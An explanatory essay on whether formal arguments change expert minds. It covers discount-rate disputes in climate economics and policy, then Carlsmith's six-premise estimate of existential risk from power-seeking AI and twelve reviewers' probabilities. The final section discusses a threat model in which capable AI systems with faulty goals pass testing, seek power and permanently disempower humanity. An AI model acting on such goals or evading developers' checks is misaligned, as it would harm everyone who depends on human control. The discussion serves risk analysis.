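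The case for matching the market is that cutting emissions competes with other investments. If capital earns 4.5% a year, $25 invested today will grow to about $2,000 in a century, so a government that instead spends the $25 to prevent $100 of damage then makes its descendants poorer. This argument is good only if someone actually invests the money, keeps it invested for the whole century, and gives the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage.

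Nordhaus also calculated that if governments applied Stern's values to everything, the world would have to save almost twice as much and cut its consumption by about 14%. This would benefit people who, on the Review's growth forecast, will consume about $94,000 a head in 2200, compared with $7,600 in 2006. Even in the Review's high-damage case, they would consume $81,000. Supporters of Stern could use the low discount rate for climate policy alone, but Nordhaus thought it would then be simpler and more honest to set a limit on warming directly.

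These calculations show what Stern's supporters are committed to, but they don't refute him, since someone could accept them and conclude that we save too little. Nordhaus's position also involves an ethical commitment, although he presented it as a matter of fitting the data. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues that choosing δ and η to match market returns is equivalent to giving a social planner the preferences of people who own capital. Using those preferences to decide how we treat people in 2200 is an ethical choice.

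### Did either man change his mind?

Nordhaus conceded at once that the Review's results were "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size", and he praised its call for a price on carbon. His own model already recommended such a price, so this was not a change of mind. His later choices of δ are more relevant to whether he changed his view.

| Version of Nordhaus's model | δ | η | Discount rate if growth is 2% |
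|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.0% at the start | 1 | 5.0% |
| 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% |
| 2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.4% |
| 2023 working paper | 1.0% | 1.5 | 4.0% |

When Nordhaus halved δ in 2007, he also doubled η, and his discount rate went up. Someone who looked only at δ would wrongly think that he had come about two-thirds of the way towards Stern. *How should we value future*, a Cato Institute article, still presents the dispute as one between Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's resulting 5.5%.

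In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) write that they changed δ and η to reflect the fall in market interest rates. They deny that their method makes any case for the social desirability of the results, and compare themselves to a marine biologist who makes no moral judgement about what whales eat. Their estimate of the social cost of carbon rose a great deal, partly because newer research led them to nearly double their estimate of climate damage. Nordhaus moved some way towards Stern's policy because of new data, but kept the method that Stern had rejected.

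Stern did not maintain a model of his own, so there is no similar series of numbers to check for a change on his side. Among other economists, Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of the formal case for Stern's low rate. He also argued that economists were much less sure which rate to use for climate change than they had supposed, which does little to support Nordhaus either.

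### What the specialists recommended

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues invited 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals to take a survey. Over 200 responded, and 185 of them gave numbers in the main survey. The researchers asked each economist to recommend a discount rate for public projects that affect future generations, and to give a range of rates they would be comfortable with. The economists also gave their own values for every part of the Ramsey rule (δ, η, growth and the risk-free interest rate), but they didn't have to use the rule itself.

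The economists' median recommended discount rate was 2%, with answers ranging from 0 to 10%. Over three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. Despite this broad agreement, the choice within that range matters a great deal, since $100 of damage a century away is worth $37 today at 1% but only $5 at 3%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of the economists and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

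The economists disagreed most about δ. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, up to 8%, which raised the mean to 1.1%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a "broad consensus" for a value at or near zero, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm it, since only 38% of the economists chose 0.1% or less.

The survey also gives some support to the idea that Stern and Nordhaus disagreed mainly over the use of market returns. Drupp and colleagues asked how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations and to forecasts of financial returns. Four-fifths of the respondents wanted some of each, so few were as far apart as Stern and Nordhaus. However, the statistical trend in the answers suggests that an economist who relied on returns alone would recommend a discount rate about 2 percentage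 points higher than one who relied on justice alone.

The Ramsey rule fits the economists' median answers much better than it fits their individual answers. The median answers give 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1%, almost exactly the median recommended rate. But when the rule is applied to each economist's own values for δ, η and growth, the implied rates average 3.5%, while the recommended rates averaged 2.3%. The two figures matched for only 36 people, and some of those matches may have been coincidental. Under the rule, if two economists agree on everything except δ, a one-point difference in δ should lead to a one-point difference in their recommended rates. In the survey, the difference was only about a third of a point.

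The simple rule treats future growth as certain, which may partly explain why most respondents recommended lower rates. A version that allows for uncertainty subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With η at 1 and σ at 3.6%, a standard figure, this lowers the rate by only about 0.13 percentage points, and most respondents were further below the simple rule than that. In their comments, respondents mentioned other considerations, such as rates that decline over time or the growing value of natural goods as they become scarce. Some economists recommended rates above the rule, often because they thought a public project should earn as much as the investments it displaces.

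Perhaps these economists had good reasons that the equation leaves out. Or perhaps many of them had a sensible-looking rate in mind and gave values for δ and η that had little to do with it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly right. Either way, agreement on δ would have narrowed the differences between economists' recommendations less than the Ramsey rule implies.

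### Why the lower rates are weak evidence of persuasion

Economists surveyed after the Stern Review gave lower discount rates than those surveyed before it. In the earlier survey, reported in *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001), 2,160 economists said what rate they would apply to efforts to limit climate change. Their median was 3% and their mean about 4%, compared with 2% and 2.3% in the later survey by Drupp and colleagues. The difference might suggest that Stern won people over, but it does not establish that.

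But Weitzman surveyed economists in general, while Drupp and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published on discounting. The later survey also asked for a rate to apply to benefits already adjusted for risk. Weitzman did not specify this, so some of his respondents may have added a margin for risk. Market interest rates and expectations of growth had also fallen by 2014, which would have lowered the answers of anyone who followed Nordhaus's method, even if they had never read Stern. The most common answer was 2% in both surveys.

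A newer survey, *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022), comes closer to repeating Weitzman's question. Economists recommended an average discount rate of 2.28% for climate damage, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 2.9 in Weitzman's survey, which suggests some convergence. But the economists who wanted a single rate for all public projects had no consensus on whether to base it on the average cost of capital, the government's cost of borrowing or the Ramsey rule, which is much the same thing Stern and Nordhaus had disagreed about fifteen years earlier.

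None of these surveys asked the same economists before and after they had followed the dispute, so none can show belief change.

### Philosophers reach the same rate

If δ and η are ethical choices, it makes sense to ask people who study ethics. Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting and compared their answers with the economists'. The philosophers' median rate was 2.4%, and the mean was 2.27% in both groups. All but one of the philosophers who gave a range included 2% in it.

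The philosophers reached a similar result with a different combination of δ and η. Among those who gave both values, the philosophers' median δ was 0.075%, against 0.5% for the economists, so they were more reluctant to favour the present. Their median η was 1.25, against 1, so they also gave less weight to benefits for people who will be richer. The lower δ reduces the discount rate, but the higher η raises it. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's medians into an updated version of Nordhaus's model, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was $219 per ton of carbon dioxide with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. The model projected warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century with either set.

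The sample is very small, since only 11 of the 29 philosophers who replied recommended a rate. Several of the others objected to reducing the question to a few numbers, so the comparison may leave out the people least likely to agree with the economists. The medians also hide a good deal of disagreement, since no philosopher held the combination of 0.075% and 1.25. When Nesje and colleagues ran the model for each philosopher and took the median result, the social cost of carbon was $112. The same method gave $130 for the economists, so the two groups still agreed, but on a price about half as high.

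Economists and philosophers differed more in their comments than in their numbers. Economists mostly suggested technical improvements to the formula, while philosophers more often wrote about rights, duties and the limits of adding up welfare. A government that needs a discount rate this year can ignore these differences and use 2%, just as the parties to the dispute over California's oil platforms could support the same plan for different reasons.

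The agreement depends on how fast consumption grows. With the two groups' median values, the Ramsey rule gives the same rate, 2.2%, when consumption grows by 1.7% a year, the economists' average forecast. One of the philosophers thought that climate change could push growth anywhere between +2% and −2%. If growth stopped, the η term would be zero, leaving only δ. Damage of $100 a century away would then be worth about $93 today on the philosophers' values and $61 on the economists', and the two groups would have to argue about pure time preference after all.

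## Did a formal argument persuade economists to lower discount rates for the far future?

Stern and Nordhaus argued about which discount rate was right. Eight years before the Stern Review, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had argued that if nobody knows the right rate, a government should use one that declines over time, so that the most distant costs and benefits get the lowest rate that might be correct. Several governments later adopted declining rates, and economists often credit his argument.

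Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, started from a common discomfort with constant discount rates. At 4% a year, a catastrophe 400 years from now counts about a fiftieth as much as the same catastrophe 300 years from now, yet almost nobody feels that the extra century matters that much. He thought most economists already sensed "in their heart of hearts that something is amiss".

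### Averaging the discount factors

A discount factor is the value today of one dollar received at a later date. Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% and will never change. Weitzman averaged the discount factors that the two rates produce, rather than taking the obvious approach of averaging the rates and discounting everything at 4%.

With continuous compounding, a dollar due in 10 years is worth 90 cents today at 1% and 50 cents at 7%. The average is 70 cents, which is what a single rate of about 3.6% would give. A dollar due in 100 years is worth 37 cents at 1% and less than a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is now about 18 cents, equivalent to a rate of 1.7%. The effective rate over t years is

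R(t) = −(1/t) ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)).

The effective rate falls over time because compound interest shrinks the 7% scenario's share of the average. At 10 years that scenario contributes 55% as much as the 1% scenario, and at 100 years only 0.25% as much. Weitzman's proof is less than a page long and covers any number of scenarios. The contribution of every scenario except the one with the lowest rate eventually becomes negligible, so the effective rate approaches the lowest rate.

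This makes a big difference to policy. By Weitzman's method, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $184 today, compared with $18 at the average rate of 4%.

### Gollier's opposite answer

Weitzman wrote that a paper by the French economist Christian Gollier had helped him clarify his own idea. In 2004 Gollier reversed the reasoning by asking what the money spent on a project would have grown into if invested elsewhere.

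Suppose a government can spend $10 today to prevent $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Weitzman's method values the benefit at $184, so the government should go ahead. But $10 invested for a century becomes $27 at 1% and $10,966 at 7%, an average of $5,497. That would pay for the damage five times over, so the government should invest the money and let the damage happen. By this method the effective rate is

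R(t) = (1/t) ln(½e^(0.01t) + ½e^(0.07t)),

which comes to 6.3% at 100 years and keeps rising towards 7%.

Both methods use the same rates and odds, and neither contains an arithmetic error. Economists called the conflict between them the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Gollier had earlier given his own reasons for declining rates, so the puzzle was mainly a challenge to Weitzman's reasoning.

### Who bears the risk?

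Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009), a working paper published in a journal the following year. They admitted that neither of them had at first rigorously justified his way of averaging. Each method contains a hidden assumption about who bears the risk of the uncertain interest rate.

In Weitzman's calculation, people today enjoy the project's benefit early by using up capital that the project will replace in a century. They bear the risk, because they can consume an extra $368 if the interest rate is 1% but only 91 cents if it is 7%. In Gollier's calculation, the government takes the $10 from other investments, and people a century from now bear the risk. They lose what the $10 would have grown to, which is $27 at 1% or $10,966 at 7%. Both men then took a simple average, as if an extra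 dollar were worth the same to people whatever the interest rate turned out to be.

But a century of 7% returns would make people much richer than a century of 1% returns, and an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Gollier and Weitzman work out the case where η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, equals 1. People then consume the same amount today whichever rate is correct, so a dollar today is worth the same to them in both scenarios and Weitzman's average needs no correction.

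Gollier's average does need a correction. After a century, people in the 7% scenario would consume about 400 times as much as people in the 1% scenario, so a dollar would be worth about one four-hundredth as much to them. Allowing for this cuts the weight on the 7% scenario from 50% to about 0.25%. The $10 then grows to an average of $54, far less than the $1,000 of damage, and the effective rate is 1.7%, the same as Weitzman's. With other values of η, Weitzman's average also needs a correction, but the two corrected methods still agree and the rate still declines towards the lowest possible rate.

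This is an unusually complete clarification, since the two sides found the missing assumption, added it and got the same number. Other economists noticed the paper, and EAERE, the European association of environmental economists, gave it the 2011 Erik Kempe Award. The case is weaker evidence that formal arguments change beliefs, because both authors had favoured declining rates before the puzzle arose.

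### The Green Book and its imitators

In 2003, before the resolution, the British government became the first to adopt declining rates, in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public projects. The new rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years and then fell in steps, reaching 1% after 300 years.

For *Looking Back at Social Discounting Policy* (2017), Groom and Hepburn interviewed a dozen people involved in decisions about discount rates in several countries. Many British officials attributed the change to what they called the "Weitzman effect", although emails from the time show that some senior government economists were sceptical of Weitzman's work. Gollier's papers also had a strong influence. Groom and Hepburn had both worked on the advice to the British government, so they were well informed about the episode but had an interest in finding that academic advice mattered.

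They give much of the credit to David Pearce, an environmental economist who was well-connected in government. In 2002 Pearce invited Gollier to speak at University College London, then proposed that the consulting firm Oxera review the evidence on declining rates. Two departments paid £10,000 each for the review, a sum small enough that ministers did not get involved. The Treasury followed Oxera's recommendations, and officials remembered no major criticism when the new Green Book came out.

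France followed in 2005, when a commission under Daniel Lebègue set a rate of 4% for risk-free projects, falling to 2% after 30 years. A 2013 French report lowered these rates to 2.5%, falling to 1.5% after 2070. In Norway, an expert committee proposed in 2012 that the risk-free rate should fall from 2.5% to 2% after 30 years. These decisions were linked. The Lebègue report cited the Green Book with approval, and people involved in the Norwegian decision told Groom and Hepburn that the British example had reassured them.

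The Dutch finance ministry accepted the argument for declining discount rates in principle but did not adopt them. The risk-free interest rate in the Netherlands was already zero in 2015, so a declining schedule would have gone negative. The ministry's advisers recommended a flat 3% rate for all projects, which included an allowance for risk.

### How fast should the rate fall?

To get a schedule of discount rates from Weitzman's proof, someone must first supply the possible rates and their probabilities. The proof also requires the uncertainty to persist. If interest rates or economic growth fluctuate around a known average, good and bad years largely cancel out and there is little reason for the discount rate to decline. But if one bad decade makes later bad decades more likely, the risk of a much poorer future grows over time, and a cautious society should save more for that future.

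Richard Newell and William Pizer tried to measure this persistence in *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), using two centuries of American interest rates. The British government based its schedule on their results, including the 1% discount rate it applied to the effects of British projects after 300 years.

In June 2026 the economists Freeman and Groom completed an independent review of the British rates for the Treasury. They called the theory behind declining rates robust but recommended a gentler decline (*Green Book Discount Rate Review*, 2026). They tested several models on British data going back to 1830. Over 300 years, the discount rate fell by only about 0.02 percentage points in a model that allowed for ordinary persistence in growth from year to year, but by about 1.3 points in one that treated slow growth as possibly permanent. It is hard to tell from the data which model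 is right, because nobody has observed permanently slow growth.

When the review began, HM Treasury's discount rates were 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that. It had stopped discounting beyond 125 years in 2018. Freeman and Groom's recommendations, which the Treasury can reject, are 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods, and a separate analysis of people's welfare for anything later than 125 years. They recommend the separate analysis because small changes in the assumptions have huge effects over such long periods. The original schedule, which set rates for 300 years and beyond, was therefore falsely precise, even though the argument for declining rates was sound.

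### Expert agreement and American policy

American economists agreed on declining discount rates long before their government acted. In 2011 the economist Maureen Cropper organized an expert panel for the Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Management and Budget, and the panel favoured declining rates. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow and many co-authors, including Nordhaus, then wrote in *Science* in 2013 that there were "compelling arguments" for them. Arrow's group published its conclusions again in 2014. Nordhaus could sign without abandoning his method, because someone who bases discount rates on market returns can still be uncertain about future returns.

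Cropper also joined Freeman, Groom and Pizer in a 2014 paper on how the United States might follow Britain and France. At the conference where they presented it, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the benefits of changing the official rates would not justify the institutional and political costs. Sunstein had convened the government's working group on the social cost of carbon, which used several constant rates in 2010. One of these, 2.5%, was a compromise between two of Newell and Pizer's models, so research on declining rates had influenced the group's choice of a constant rate but had not led it to adopt a declining one.

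The United States adopted a declining schedule only in November 2023, in an appendix to Circular A-4, the federal guide to analysing regulations. The same revision cut the main rate from 3% to 2% and dropped an alternative rate of 7%. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the outside reviewers thought fundamental parts of the changes to discounting were ill-advised, though a reviewer could object to the 2% rate without objecting to a declining schedule. Cordes, one of the reviewers, supported a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

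President Trump ordered the new circular revoked in January 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the budget office rescinded it that February and restored the 2003 version, with its constant rates of 3% and 7%. The government uses 7% throughout its accounts for the deregulation programme, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. In *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, EDGI objects that nearly ten months after the order, the administration had still not asked for peer review or public comment. The revised circular had applied to proposed regulations only since March 2024, so the declining schedule was in use for less than a year, and the government needed no new economic argument to remove it.

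The government has returned to constant rates, but experts have not. Freeman and Groom surveyed 80 people, mostly academics, for the British review, and 80% said the discount rate should vary with the length of the project. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent economists in general. They also did not all share Weitzman's reasons. Some expected growth to slow over the next century, and others thought it wrong to favour the present over future generations. At least one wanted higher rates for the distant future. The earlier survey by Drupp and colleagues asked for a single rate, so it does not show whether economists think the rate should vary.

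### Why did this argument succeed?

Weitzman's readers already agreed on discounting costs and benefits and on averaging over uncertain outcomes, and they could hardly deny that interest rates a century from now are uncertain. His proof was short enough for an official to follow. When the argument turned out to have a gap, anyone with a calculator could see it by working the same example in two ways.

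Declining rates also made only a modest difference in practice. Under the 2003 British schedule, £1,000 of benefit a century away was worth about £51, compared with £32 at a constant 3.5% and £3 at the 6% that the Treasury had used before. Most of the increase came from cutting the starting rate from 6% to 3.5%, and Weitzman's argument had little to do with that cut. The Treasury had stopped basing its rate on private investment returns and begun using the Ramsey rule.

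Falling interest rates explain some of the other reductions. The 2% rate in the 2023 American circular came from a 30-year average of government bond yields. But lower interest rates are a reason to reduce the discount rate at every date, and do not by themselves explain why it should decline over time. In the Netherlands, they were a reason not to adopt a declining rate.

Politics explains more of Britain's move to a lower discount rate than Weitzman's proof does. Tony Blair's government wanted to modernize the country's infrastructure, and some civil servants thought the 6% rate was unfair to projects with distant benefits. The Treasury set up a group to review the problem in 1998, the year Weitzman's paper came out, so officials were already looking for a reason to value the future more highly when economists supplied one. No survey recorded economists' views on declining rates before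 and after they read the proof. Weitzman said many were already uneasy with constant rates, so the proof may have persuaded them mainly that they could defend a view they already found attractive.

The French case is a rough test of how officials treat a less welcome conclusion. In 2010 a government report led by Gollier kept the declining discount rates for safe projects and added a risk premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. The premium could exceed 4 percentage points for transport, which led to high discount rates there. The departments concerned resisted, and the government did not implement the recommendations. The departments accepted the 2013 report, which kept Gollier's approach to risk but lowered the premium.

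## What happens when experts put numbers on the same AI risk argument?

Stern and Nordhaus could put their different values into one formula, the Ramsey rule. The nearest equivalent in the dispute over AI is a chain of six premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used it to examine one particular worry: that people will build very capable AI systems with faulty goals, that these systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that humanity will permanently lose control. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability:

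1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
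4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event, not necessarily extinction, that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization.

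He found the third premise especially hard to judge. Developers choose AI systems that behave well in tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals, so a faulty goal could survive testing. But developers will also look for deception, and the threat of lawsuits and regulation gives them reasons to hold back a system they doubt. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far less than the loss of all human control.

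Carlsmith wanted readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". He gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" is hard to disagree with precisely. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he wrote that his lowest and highest guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities of roughly 0.1% and 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

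In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no reasons or new premise values in the note announcing the change, but he may have revised premise 5. In an earlier reply to a reviewer, he said he was considering this because most scenarios where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be ones where it takes over completely. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to just over 10%, though he may have changed several values.

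### Twelve reviewers and one chain

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to put their own probabilities on the premises. It asked only for "a loose sense" of where they stood on each claim in the form it sent them, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith collected the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he later updated. The table shows these probabilities as percentages, with each premise shortened to a word or two. The last row comes from a separate group of 21 superforecasters, generalists who have made unusually accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments.

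| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Takeover | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
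| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
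| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The experts' overall estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, so working from the same premises did not bring them to agreement. It did show what several of their disagreements were about. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that the systems will be feasible by 2070, but thinks major damage is very likely if the first three premises all hold. The anonymous reviewer is confident that the systems will be feasible and expects people to learn from early failures before the damage gets that bad.

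Thorstad's overall estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and almost all of the difference comes from premises 3 and 5. Thorstad thought the technology was more likely to arrive by 2070 than Carlsmith did, so a better forecast of AI capabilities would do almost nothing to resolve their dispute.

Some of the spread may come from reviewers interpreting the premises differently rather than disagreeing about them. According to the summary of the second anonymous review, the reviewer may have misread premise 6, and Carlsmith admits that his wording is loose enough for two people to read it as different claims. The reviewers are also not a representative sample of experts. Open Philanthropy chose them, and an academic economist who wrote a thirteenth review did not want it published in this form.

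Of the twelve, only Soares replaced the chain with a shorter one. He kept premise 1, assigned 95% to a version of premise 3, and assigned another 95% to everything after it. Others used Carlsmith's structure but criticized it. Kokotajlo thought so many stages might bias the answer, Lifland wanted to start from what success would require, and the first anonymous reviewer asked for something simpler.

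### Finding the premises that matter

Suppose a sceptic accepts Carlsmith's first two values but puts 10%, 30%, 10% and 50% on the other four. The sceptic's total is 0.08%, about 66 times lower than Carlsmith's. That factor of 66 is the product of four smaller ones: 4 for premise 3 (40% against 10%), 2.17 for premise 4, 4 for premise 5 and 1.9 for premise 6. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each premise's share of the gap is

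ln(Carlsmith's value / sceptic's value) ÷ ln(Carlsmith's total / sceptic's total).

The shares are about 33%, 18%, 33% and 15%. On the log scale, a premise's contribution doesn't depend on the order in which the sceptic adopts Carlsmith's values, but in percentage points it would. Adopting his value for premise 3 first would raise the sceptic's total by 0.23 points, while adopting it last would raise it by 3.9 points.

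Putting numbers on the argument has clarified the pair's dispute without changing their beliefs. They now know that premises 3 and 5 together account for two-thirds of their disagreement, and that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe matters much less. They also know that one good argument will not be enough, because even if the sceptic gave way completely on premise 3, the total would still be only 0.3%.

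The superforecasters' answers show how useful it can be to put a number on each premise. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares his probabilities with the medians that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected in 2023. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to each of the first three premises, including the one about the difficulty of alignment. They gave much lower probabilities to the last three, with the largest difference on premise 5 (5% against his 40%). They were more optimistic because they thought people would stop a dangerous system before it took over, not because they doubted the technology or thought it would be easy to make safe.

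The shares can also mislead, because they treat each premise as a separate dispute. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies and governments will be careless with AI. If they are careless, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true, and if they are careful, each has a 5% chance. Taken separately, each premise has a 20% chance, and multiplying the three gives 0.8%. But carelessness makes them come true together, so the correct figure is

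0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 10%.

Someone who conditioned properly would put 20% on premise 3, then 65% on premise 4 and 79% on premise 5. Most people would find it hard to produce those jumps by intuition. If two people disagreed only about how likely carelessness was, they would give different probabilities for all three premises, and they might argue about each in turn without ever mentioning carelessness.

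Readers also can't tell from the shares what evidence would change either person's mind. In a later project between sceptics and people worried about AI, the questions most informative to each group were "fairly distinct", according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

### Do long chains give low answers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AI is likely to destroy humanity, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of breaking an event into many steps and then not raising the probabilities of later steps enough to reflect that the earlier ones have happened. In a well-known example from 2015, the journalist Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

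Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to assign about 50% to each step. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between these figures, and Soares suspected that it was largely a product of the format.

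Soares then tried the longer chain himself. His quick values for its six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His own three premises had given 77%, so the longer chain lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but left it far above Carlsmith's 5%. For these two people at least, the format explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest comes from disagreement about the premises. Carlsmith had expected this in the 2021 forum discussion, where he doubted that his critics would accept his individual values and object only to multiplying them.

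Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises. He got 5% again, but conceded that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in six. His main reply was that some claims require many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it would be a mistake not to break the prediction into parts. He agreed with Soares that a good breakdown should make any common cause a separate premise, as one could do with carelessness in the example above.

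Gregory Lewis, who had forecasting experience, partly defended the method in the same forum discussion. He wrote that forecasters of world events tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking what would have to happen at each step usually corrects this. His experience is relevant, but it comes from questions that are settled much sooner and have clearer answers.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made only catastrophe depend on a chain of conditions. He argued that one could equally say humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions,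 so the estimate also needs a probability that all three are necessary.

A disagreement about the starting probability underlies this, and none of the six premises represents it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, argued in the forum discussion that giving catastrophe a 5% chance is just as confident a prediction as giving it a 95% chance. He saw catastrophe as what would happen if nothing surprising intervened. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen, and that we consider this one only because of a particular argument, so we have to ask how likely that argument is to be right. Christiano explained why a low starting point is reasonable, but not how far a good argument should raise it.

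### Missing routes and missing dates

Multiplying the conditional probabilities, even if each is accurate, leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. For example, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore described his total as a lower bound and suggested adding one or two percentage points. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall, so he may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind or distrusted the multiplication. Lifland's figure rose from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he included every existential catastrophe involving AI.

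Bates, who also writes as Froolow, has examined uncertainty about both the values and the structure. *Dissolving AI Risk* dealt with the values. An invented example shows why whole distributions matter. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average of the possible products is 1.6%, the same as if every premise were given 50%. But the median is only 0.07%, because most of the average comes from the few cases in which nearly every value is high. A reader who looks at the median will feel much safer than one who looks at the average, although both have the same information.

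In a second essay, Bates pointed out that Carlsmith's chain has no dates, although the risk depends on whether a catastrophe happens before someone solves the alignment problem. In Bates's 2022 survey of people in the AI risk community, the median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. Both dates are very uncertain, so when Bates simulated the timing thousands of times, the solution sometimes came first, despite its slightly later median. This lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, with no change to the probability of any step in the chain.

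Changing one structural assumption thus lowered the estimate by about a third, and people could not have found this by refining their six values, however carefully. The new model also makes a doubtful assumption, as Bates acknowledges, by treating alignment as a single discovery that ends the danger completely. And a reduction of a third is small compared with the differences between the reviewers. Bates's stronger point is that people in this field had worked far more on the values than on the structure, so nobody knows how much other structural changes would matter.

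### The interactive model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in 2023. Users can compare their result with the reviewers' and give more weight to the reviewers they trust. They can also include broader considerations that do not fit the chain, such as what has happened to other species when a more capable one appeared.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. This is surprisingly high, since the middle two of the twelve overall figures in the table are 2% and 3.5%. The model probably multiplies the median answers for each premise, which gives about 9%, although no reviewer held that combination of views. For the superforecasters, the same procedure gives 0.2%, which is lower than their median overall figure of 1%. Neither method is wrong, but 9.15% is falsely precise, and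 a reader could easily mistake it for a typical reviewer's opinion.

The model also fits a smooth curve to the spread of opinion. On that curve, only about 5% of experts put the risk above 27%, but three of the twelve reviewers put it at 30% or more. The mismatch probably arises because the model fits each premise separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that someone who is pessimistic about one premise is usually pessimistic about the rest.

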